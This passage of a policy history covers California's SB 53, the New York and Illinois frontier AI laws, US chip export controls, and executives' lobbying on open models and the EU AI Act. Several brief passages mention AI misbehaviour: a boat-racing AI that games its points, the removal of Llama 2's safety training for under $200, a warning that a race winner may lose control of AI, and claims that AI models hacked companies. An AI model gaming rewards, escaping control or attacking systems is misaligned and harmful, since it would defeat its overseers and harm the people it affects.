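Newsom's experts published a draft in March 2025 and their final report on 17 June. Their leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time. The group recommended that developers disclose their risks and safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers. The March draft already emphasised transparency, so California's move towards it began before Amodei's June article.

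Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that he added the experts' findings in July. The bill's sponsors then matched its main provisions to the experts' report one by one, in a letter printed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They also wrote that publishing safety protocols was in line with what companies had already promised, and that the bill demanded little compared with what large developers were doing voluntarily.

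The report is a strong alternative to the companies' own documents as an explanation for SB 53. But the two explanations aren't entirely separate, because the experts wrote after the Seoul commitments, when company frameworks were already part of the field they were studying. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and later that year the company named him its first chief global affairs officer. Both appointments came after the report, and there's no sign that he expected either while writing it, but career moves like these make people suspect regulatory capture.

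Lawmakers departed from the report on company size and independent evaluation. The experts had warned against using size to decide which companies to cover, since small firms can build powerful models, but SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They had also stressed independent evaluation, but the legislature removed the bill's requirement that audits begin in 2030.

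That was one of many late cuts. The bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. The bill's opponents were mostly trade associations, and their lobbying probably changed the final text more than anything Amodei published.

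Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### What SB 53 took from Anthropic's policy

| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | SB 53, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the document | "Technical and organizational protocols" for managing risk | "Documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk | Almost copied |
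| Size of a catastrophe | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Tightened |
| Test results | Published after release where possible, sometimes with a delay | Summary published by the time of release | Tightened |
| Pause | Training or release waits until safeguards are ready | No such duty | Left out |

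The definition in SB 53 came from SB 1047, which referred to protocols "used to manage the risks of developing and operating covered models". Anthropic's announcement had described protocols to help it "manage the risks of developing increasingly capable AI systems". Both texts also call the protocols "technical and organizational", but that is weak evidence of borrowing because "technical and organisational measures" is a stock phrase in European data protection law. The two similarities together are unlikely to be a coincidence, and someone who drafted SB 1047 had probably read Anthropic's announcement. The definition has little effect on what companies must do.

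A much more important omission is that SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a large developer must pause. The law does require the developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it decides to release a model.

### The three laws in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined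 up to $1 million per violation.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York ended up with a similar law. Its legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

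In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than the ones California dropped would have.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei listed all three among the laws that Anthropic had helped pass. This somewhat overstates Anthropic's role in New York. When the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly complained that it was too broad and could endanger smaller companies.

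### Do the laws only write existing practice into statute?

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told lawmakers that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Critics think a law based on the leading companies' existing practices requires little change from them and may not protect the public much better than those practices already did. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questions whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

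Anthropic replied that without a law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or for misleading the public about whether it complies. No one could impose such fines under Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alone.

Anthropic soon provided evidence for its own warning when it weakened its promise to pause in 2026. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete With Its AI Peers* covered the change. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, explained that under the original policy Anthropic would stop building models if it couldn't make sure they were safe. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which included an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

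SB 53 didn't prevent this. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken its promises publicly, though it can't quietly ignore them. The penalties are also modest. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

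In July 2023, Amodei asked the Senate to require models to pass tests before release. In the 2026 essay, he explained that Anthropic had later settled on transparency because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have targeted the wrong ones. He had seen this happen with the company's own policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work. By the time he wrote the essay, he was calling for binding tests again. His explanation for choosing transparency is plausible, and fuller than any OpenAI has given for Altman's change of mind on licensing, but transparency was also cheaper for Anthropic.

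### Who shaped the transparency laws?

Anthropic's policy came before SB 1047 and SB 53 but after Wiener's outline, which already contained the main idea. The distinctive wording suggests that Anthropic supplied a definition. Most likely, ARC provided the idea and Anthropic provided some of the language.

Officials named the executives mainly to explain why the subject mattered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an Altman essay for the prediction that artificial general intelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, though Altman had made that prediction about superintelligence, a more advanced stage. The committee also retold Amodei's story of an AI that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing. It relied on the expert report when it discussed the bill's provisions. This fits Kingdon's view that famous people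 influence the agenda while specialists write the policy alternatives. The clearest exception is the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047, for which Wiener credited Anthropic, but Newsom vetoed that bill.

A transparency law could probably have passed without any executive's essay or speech. Wiener already had ARC's idea, Biden's compute threshold and the experts' recommendations, and he knew from the veto what Newsom wouldn't sign. The companies helped most by showing that publishing a safety framework was practical. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by campaigners, had argued in 2024 that many developers already took similar precautions, and SB 53's sponsors made much the same argument in 2025. Less has come of Amodei's Bletchley speech, since he had hoped for testing and auditing, and only Illinois has required audits.

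California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the other two take effect in January. Some federal bills from 2026 would override state laws like these.

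## Rivalry with China: the essays of 2024 and 2025 and the controls on chip exports

While state legislators debated safety frameworks, AI executives were also arguing that democracies must build the most capable AI before authoritarian governments do. Both parties in Washington liked the argument, but it can lead to two different policies. One is to build more data centres and power plants at home, so that more computing power keeps American companies ahead. The other is to use export controls to keep China from buying the chips it needs to catch up. Altman mostly asked for more building, and Amodei for stricter controls. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, also wanted America to lead, but partly by selling chips to China.

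### Altman asked for more computing power

In "Who will control the future of AI?", published in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024, Altman described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, with "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat* (Ma, 2024) summarised his reasons: authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake America, and if they succeeded, they could force companies to hand over users' data and could use AI to develop new cyberweapons.

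Altman wanted better security at AI companies, far more infrastructure, a "commercial diplomacy policy" for AI, and new international bodies to set norms. He included export controls in the diplomacy policy. Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* excerpts a passage in which Altman asked for "clarity" about the rules, a much milder request than a ban. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* called the argument familiar but the proposals more detailed than before. Altman told Axios (2024) that he didn't see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington.

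On 23 September 2024, Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on his own website. The essay doesn't mention China. It argues for building more infrastructure on the grounds that AI would otherwise be scarce, becoming "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich (quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). A year later, OpenAI (2025) combined this argument with the one about rivalry with China in a policy blueprint. It contrasted China's 33 nuclear reactors under construction with America's zero, then quoted the essay on the need for compute and energy.

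One clear advantage of building as a policy is that it doesn't depend on catching smugglers or persuading allies. By August 2025 Altman had told reporters his instinct was that chip controls don't work, because China could find ways around them. But building can't guarantee a lead if Chinese companies can buy the same chips and build too. OpenAI would also benefit directly, as one of the largest users of whatever the government helped to build.

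Biden and Trump both supported building AI infrastructure. Biden's White House discussed data centres with Altman, Amodei and Huang on 12 September 2024, eleven days before Altman published his essay "The Intelligence Age", and in January 2025 Biden ordered federal agencies to offer land for data centres. A week later Altman stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion of private money on AI infrastructure. The essay is unlikely to have started any of this, though OpenAI's private lobbying may have helped.

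### Amodei wanted to keep chips from China

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about what AI could do for health and poverty. But he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy, since it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals preferred to join.

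In a footnote, Amodei credited a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, with roughly the same strategy. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the *Journal of Political Risk*, pointed out that the blocking had already started and said the offer to share benefits was the new part.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Many commentators concluded that Chinese engineers had got around the controls by learning to use fewer chips. Amodei replied on 29 January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

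Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. He put V3, the model underneath R1, about a factor of two behind the best American models on the same cost curve. By these estimates, V3 would have been on trend if it cost one-eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. DeepSeek also reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, so it had substantial computing power.

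He then argued that cheaper training makes chips more important, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models, and whoever has more chips gains more from each efficiency improvement. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone, and could perhaps make the lead last by using AI to build better AI. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

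This is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had made the controls pointless. It is weaker on what a lead would achieve, and Amodei said it was unclear whether one would last. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, asked him about the tension between denying China chips and believing that AI will help everyone. His answer in the essay was that he wanted to deny China only military dominance, not medicine or science. But the same chips can serve all three, so controls on hardware can't restrict only the military uses.

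Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejected the goal itself. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". In his view, nobody knows how to control such AI, so a country that wins the race may simply be the first to lose control. (The alternative, coordination with China on safety, returned with the September 2026 call to slow AI development.)

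Amodei also had a commercial interest in chip controls, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That interest may be small if, as he claimed at Davos, Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese companies (TBPN Digest, *Dario Amodei at Davos*, 2026). On the same occasion, he compared selling China advanced chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons.

### Two studies of the executives' rhetoric

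Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared "The Intelligence Age" with "Machines of Loving Grace" and found four rhetorical moves in both:

- Self-exemption: the writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets, but went on to predict a doubled human lifespan.
- Teleological naturalization: the writer presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman placed it after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
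- Qualified acknowledgment: the writer admits a risk and immediately absorbs it into an optimistic story.
- Implicit indispensability: the writer describes a future that depends on companies like his own while barely mentioning the company.

Barkett thinks two rivals with such different styles converged because of their companies' position, and not only through choice or imitation. That is hard to establish from two essays, especially without a comparison essay by someone who doesn't run an AI company. Barkett also gives too little weight to some of Amodei's doubts. Amodei wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and he proposed the entente strategy in response, so his admission of risk did affect his argument here.

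Barkett concedes that this kind of close reading "does not establish how those texts are received". The study can show the essays' methods of persuasion, but it offers no evidence that the essays persuaded any officials.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied a larger sample: 14 texts that seven technology executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. He coded each sentence for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, then scored each text by subtracting the number of statements that challenged this belief from the number that supported it.

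Altman's "The Intelligence Age" scored among the texts most favourable to technology, and much more so than his *Washington Post* article two months earlier. "Machines of Loving Grace" fell into a milder category, "Benign Techno-Optimism", because Amodei also proposed political remedies. His 2023 remarks at Bletchley Park scored as strongly critical. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable source of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to technology over time.

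As Pérez-Urbina acknowledges, with only two texts per author, "over time" means the difference between one text and another, often written for different audiences. His scoring also counts any rebuttal of a concern as support for the doctrine, whether or not the rebuttal is correct. Like Barkett, he did not study the texts' effects on society. He did suggest causes, including competition with China and the new administration's support for American dominance, so on his account politics was shaping the executives' writing at least as much as the reverse.

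Huang is one of the 19 people Pérez-Urbina identified as the AI elite, but he wrote none of the 14 texts. The study left out speeches and interviews unless they had been published as articles, and Huang made his case mostly by speaking rather than writing.

### Huang's case for selling to China

In Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the export controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to 50%, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors motivation and government support.

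Huang argues that export controls give the United States a few years' lead but create a permanent rival. His argument depends on software as much as on chips. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's software, which works only with Nvidia's chips, and by his count about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If those researchers keep using American products, he reasons, much of the world's AI will run on American technology. If Washington cuts them off, Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, will have a huge home market without its main competitor, and it can use the revenue to improve its chips and then sell them abroad.

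Amodei's best reply is his argument in the DeepSeek essay that Huawei's chips were much less capable and that China might not be able to make enough of them. As long as that remains true, an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to the country's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry whatever Washington did. In August 2025, soon after the United States let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. That weakened Huang's argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, but it also suggests that Beijing was less desperate for foreign chips than Amodei's argument implies.

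The two men also disagreed about smuggling. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales", and Huang said in May that there was no evidence of diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the law.

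### Who won each decision

| Date | Decision | Outcome closer to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce Department bars sales of top AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools to China | Amodei's later position |
| October 2023 | It extends the ban to chips Nvidia had adapted for China | Amodei |
| December 2024 | It adds controls on memory chips and more equipment | Amodei |
| January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion rule" limits chip sales to most of the world | Amodei |
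| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Amodei |
| May 2025 | It withdraws the diffusion rule | Huang |
| July–August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Huang |
| November 2025 | Trump rules out selling China the best Blackwell chips | Amodei |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% cut; Congress drops a bill to put American buyers first | Huang |
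| January 2026 | Commerce Department sets case-by-case licensing for the H200 | Huang |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree on a bill to bar Blackwell sales for at least 18 months | Mostly Amodei |

Until 2025, the dispute over chip controls was mainly between Nvidia's engineers and the Commerce Department. The 2022 rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had slower connections to other chips. The department responded with a rule based mainly on computing power, and Nvidia designed the H20, which is slow at training models but good at running them. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that officials should ban the H20.

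Huang didn't always get what he wanted when he met the president. In early April 2025 he attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. Within days the government imposed the restriction anyway, at an expected cost to Nvidia of $5.5 billion.

Huang had more success that summer. He met Trump in July, and days later Nvidia announced that it would get its export licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said America wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", a cruder version of Huang's argument. Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and the Commerce Department began issuing licences two days later. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%.

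In December 2025 Huang visited Trump and Republican senators. He opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Anthropic supported it. Its national security policy chief, Tarun Chhabra, had just testified to a Senate subcommittee about access to advanced chips, and criticised even the Biden administration for failing to act decisively or rapidly enough (Chhabra, 2025). Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill, and on 8 December Trump approved H200 sales.

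Huang had more trouble persuading Congress in 2026. In March a House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip chips with a way to detect diversion. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method, such as location checks or periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers could prepare for scheduled audits. Rehman also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the bill's deadlines, but gives no evidence of who asked for the change. In June, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, backed another bipartisan bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

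In July lawmakers put three export-control measures into the defence bill, and Beijing protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One was the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the Blackwell ban. Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked the administration to remove or soften the measures (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Huang wouldn't take part in the president's negotiations with Xi Jinping. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) covered the Democrats' pressure on Trump during Xi's visit that September.

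Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after reports that he had, among other things, an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Some people suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. Mollman and Feldman report that during his absence Trump phoned him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board.

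Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described growing anger at Nvidia in both parties. At the December hearing, Warren accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, became the last key lawmaker to accept the three measures. The scandal probably made it easier for him to accept them, but they had entered the bill four months before the scandal.

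The United States still allows H200 sales to China case by case, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has yet to pass the defence bill, which Trump would then have to sign.

### Did officials already hold the view?

Some US officials had acted to preserve the American lead over China in chips two years before the essays. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The first export controls followed three weeks later. According to an interview with Sullivan that techyes reposted, he imposed them despite an "extreme backlash" from technology companies. Amodei asked the Senate to protect the AI supply chain in July 2023, nine months after the controls began.

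*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) is unlikely to have prompted the January 2025 diffusion rule, although it appeared only a week earlier. In the article, published in The Wall Street Journal on 6 January, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for stronger controls. Analysts quoted it when they discussed the rule on a CSIS podcast, *AI Diffusion Framework*. But drafts of the rule were already circulating in December, and officials could not have written a long, worldwide licensing scheme in a week. Amodei and Pottinger also opened the article by saying that legislators in both parties recognised the need for America to lead.

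The April 2025 restriction on the H20 fits Amodei's writing better, since he had named the chip in his DeepSeek essay ten weeks earlier. In March, Anthropic also asked the White House for tighter controls (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). But on the day the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Trump's officials were already discussing limits on the H20, and Lutnick suggested stronger controls at his confirmation hearing (McKay, *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*). Within a week, Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had asked for H20 restrictions too. DeepSeek's success, which Trump had already called a "wake-up call" (quoted in Turkel, *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*), would probably have been enough to prompt all of these moves.

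Official bodies were also describing AI development as a race before most of the essays could have spread the idea. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence first, as GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recounts. The most distinctive part of Amodei's entente strategy, sharing AI's benefits with countries in return for their support for democracy, didn't become policy. Trump's July 2025 programme to promote AI exports offers allies American products with no condition that they promote democracy.

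Some ideas and people also moved from government to Anthropic. Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council before joining the company, and Pottinger drew on his experience in the first Trump White House when he wrote the article with Amodei. The essays may have given officials a clearer account of why chips matter more as training gets cheaper, but there is little sign that they caused any particular control.

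The evidence for Huang's influence is stronger. His meetings came just before several decisions, Lutnick repeated his reasoning, and Trump publicly described bargaining with him over the 15%. But Lutnick also linked the H20 decision to trade talks over China's rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed, so Huang may not have been the deciding factor. Trump also refused to allow sales of the best Blackwell chips, the product Huang most wanted to offer.

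Few of the policies that either side won have lasted. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply with it, and reversed the H20 restriction after three months. Huang's H200 sales, however, have been legal for almost a year, and the Blackwell ban now before Congress would still allow them.

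## Executives who argued for lighter rules: open models and the delay of the EU AI Act

Like Jensen Huang, other executives asked governments for lighter rules. In the United States, Mark Zuckerberg argued against restricting open-weight models, such as those Meta was giving away. In Europe, Altman, Zuckerberg and the heads of dozens of European companies criticised the EU's AI Act, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of its main requirements.

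### Zuckerberg's case for open models

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg published an essay to go with it, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced several companies' own versions of Unix, and expected open AI to become the industry standard in the same way. (By the usual definition Llama isn't open source. Its licence made companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users ask for Meta's permission.)

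He argued that a business that rents a closed model depends on a supplier who can change the model, the price or the terms. With an open model, the business can adapt the software to its own needs and keep its data to itself. He also argued that wide access would stop a few companies from controlling the technology.

Zuckerberg treated accidents and deliberate misuse as separate safety problems. He thought open models should cause fewer accidents because outsiders can examine them. He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can counter misuse by individuals and small groups because they have the computing power to run far more copies. This is a reasonable argument for hacking, since a company can use the same model to find its own weak points first. But it is weak for biological weapons, because extra computing power does little for people who are already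 infected, and a vaccine takes months to make.

Zuckerberg also argued that closing models would not keep American AI from China. He wrote that spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, so secrecy would mostly hurt America and its allies. But anyone can download open weights, and in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use.

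Mark Zuckerberg was unusually frank about Meta's commercial reasons for giving Llama away. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little revenue by doing this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. He resented Apple's control over what Meta could build for phones and didn't want to depend on a competitor again for AI. Meta would also benefit if outside developers improved Llama or made it cheaper to run. Restrictions on open weights would therefore have hurt Meta more than most of its rivals.

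### The Commerce Department's report

A week after the essay, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the open models then available. It recommended that officials watch for new risks and consider restrictions later if the evidence justified them (NTIA, 2024).

The essay didn't determine the report's timing. Biden's October 2023 executive order had given the department 270 days, until late July 2024, to report. NTIA had requested public comments in February and received 332, including some from Meta (NTIA, 2024).

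NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) centers on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond the dangers of closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models that people have already downloaded. NTIA counted only this added danger and found little to act on. For example, it concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.

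NTIA was much less confident than Zuckerberg. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It warned that users can remove a model's safeguards, and that once a model is downloaded, its developer can't see how it is used or take it back. One of its examples was Meta's Llama 2, which may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. NTIA also admitted that its approach might produce proof of a model's dangers only after release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

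Some safety researchers thought the danger was already clear enough. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But several civil-society groups sided with Meta on this issue. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024) welcomed the report's attention to the benefits of open models for public safety, competition and research. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, emphasised the report's finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions.

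Meta's earlier comments may have had some influence, but a group of mostly academic researchers, including Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, had set out the idea of marginal risk in a February 2024 paper. NTIA noted that commenters generally accepted the idea.

### DeepSeek and the 2025 AI Action Plan

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025, which strengthened Zuckerberg's argument. Restricting American models could no longer prevent people from getting a strong open model, and developers around the world might build on Chinese ones instead. Days later, Zuckerberg told investors that an open standard for AI would emerge and that it ought to be American. Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

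R1 also illustrated the opposite worry, because Meta's openness had helped a Chinese competitor. DeepSeek had built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Llama.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, exactly a year after Zuckerberg's essay. The administration wanted to encourage open models while leaving each developer free to decide whether to release its weights. The AI Action Plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. To encourage open models, the administration proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power.

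This is close to what Zuckerberg had argued, but several other people in or near the administration had reached the same view. In March 2024, four months before Zuckerberg's essay, JD Vance, then a senator, had recommended open source as a remedy for political bias in AI. The investor Marc Andreessen had also campaigned for open source. DeepSeek probably mattered more than any of them, because its open model had just alarmed the stock market, which made it much easier to warn about Chinese open models.

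### Meta changes its mind twice

A week after the Action Plan, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its openness. Over the following year Meta released some models openly and kept others closed, both of which the Action Plan allowed.

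In August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to his original position. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open models, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). In a 6,500-word essay published the same day, Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models and asked Washington instead to remove the hurdles that American ones face, such as limits on training data.

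Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. According to Fortune (2026), he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter, and called on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. His objection applies to closed models too, but open weights make the problem worse, mainly because no one can withdraw a model once people have copies.

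Meta's views on openness have followed its business interests fairly closely. It became more cautious in 2025, while it was spending heavily to take the lead. Nolan suggests that its return to openness may be an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Officials therefore have some reason to doubt that Meta will keep releasing its best models, though this doesn't make the case for open models wrong.

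### OpenAI and the draft AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because one model can do many tasks, only some of them risky. By 2022 lawmakers were considering whether to treat such models as high-risk by default.

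OpenAI tried to prevent this. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI asked for four main things:

- General-purpose models should not count as high-risk by default.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a model high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work.
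- Minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description, should be exempt.
- Companies should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 met the first two requests. It gave makers of powerful models a shorter list of duties instead, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions also "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment of general-purpose models.

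Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let lawmakers make them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request and supported the EU's aims.

Altman's own intervention was more public and achieved less. On 24 May 2023, eight days after he asked the Senate to license AI models, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that his main complaint was again the high-risk category. He also said he had heard that the draft would "get pulled back" (DW, 2023). Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the bill, replied that he didn't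 see "any dilution happening anytime soon", according to Daily Sabah, and the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, said the rules were not up for negotiation. On 26 May, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

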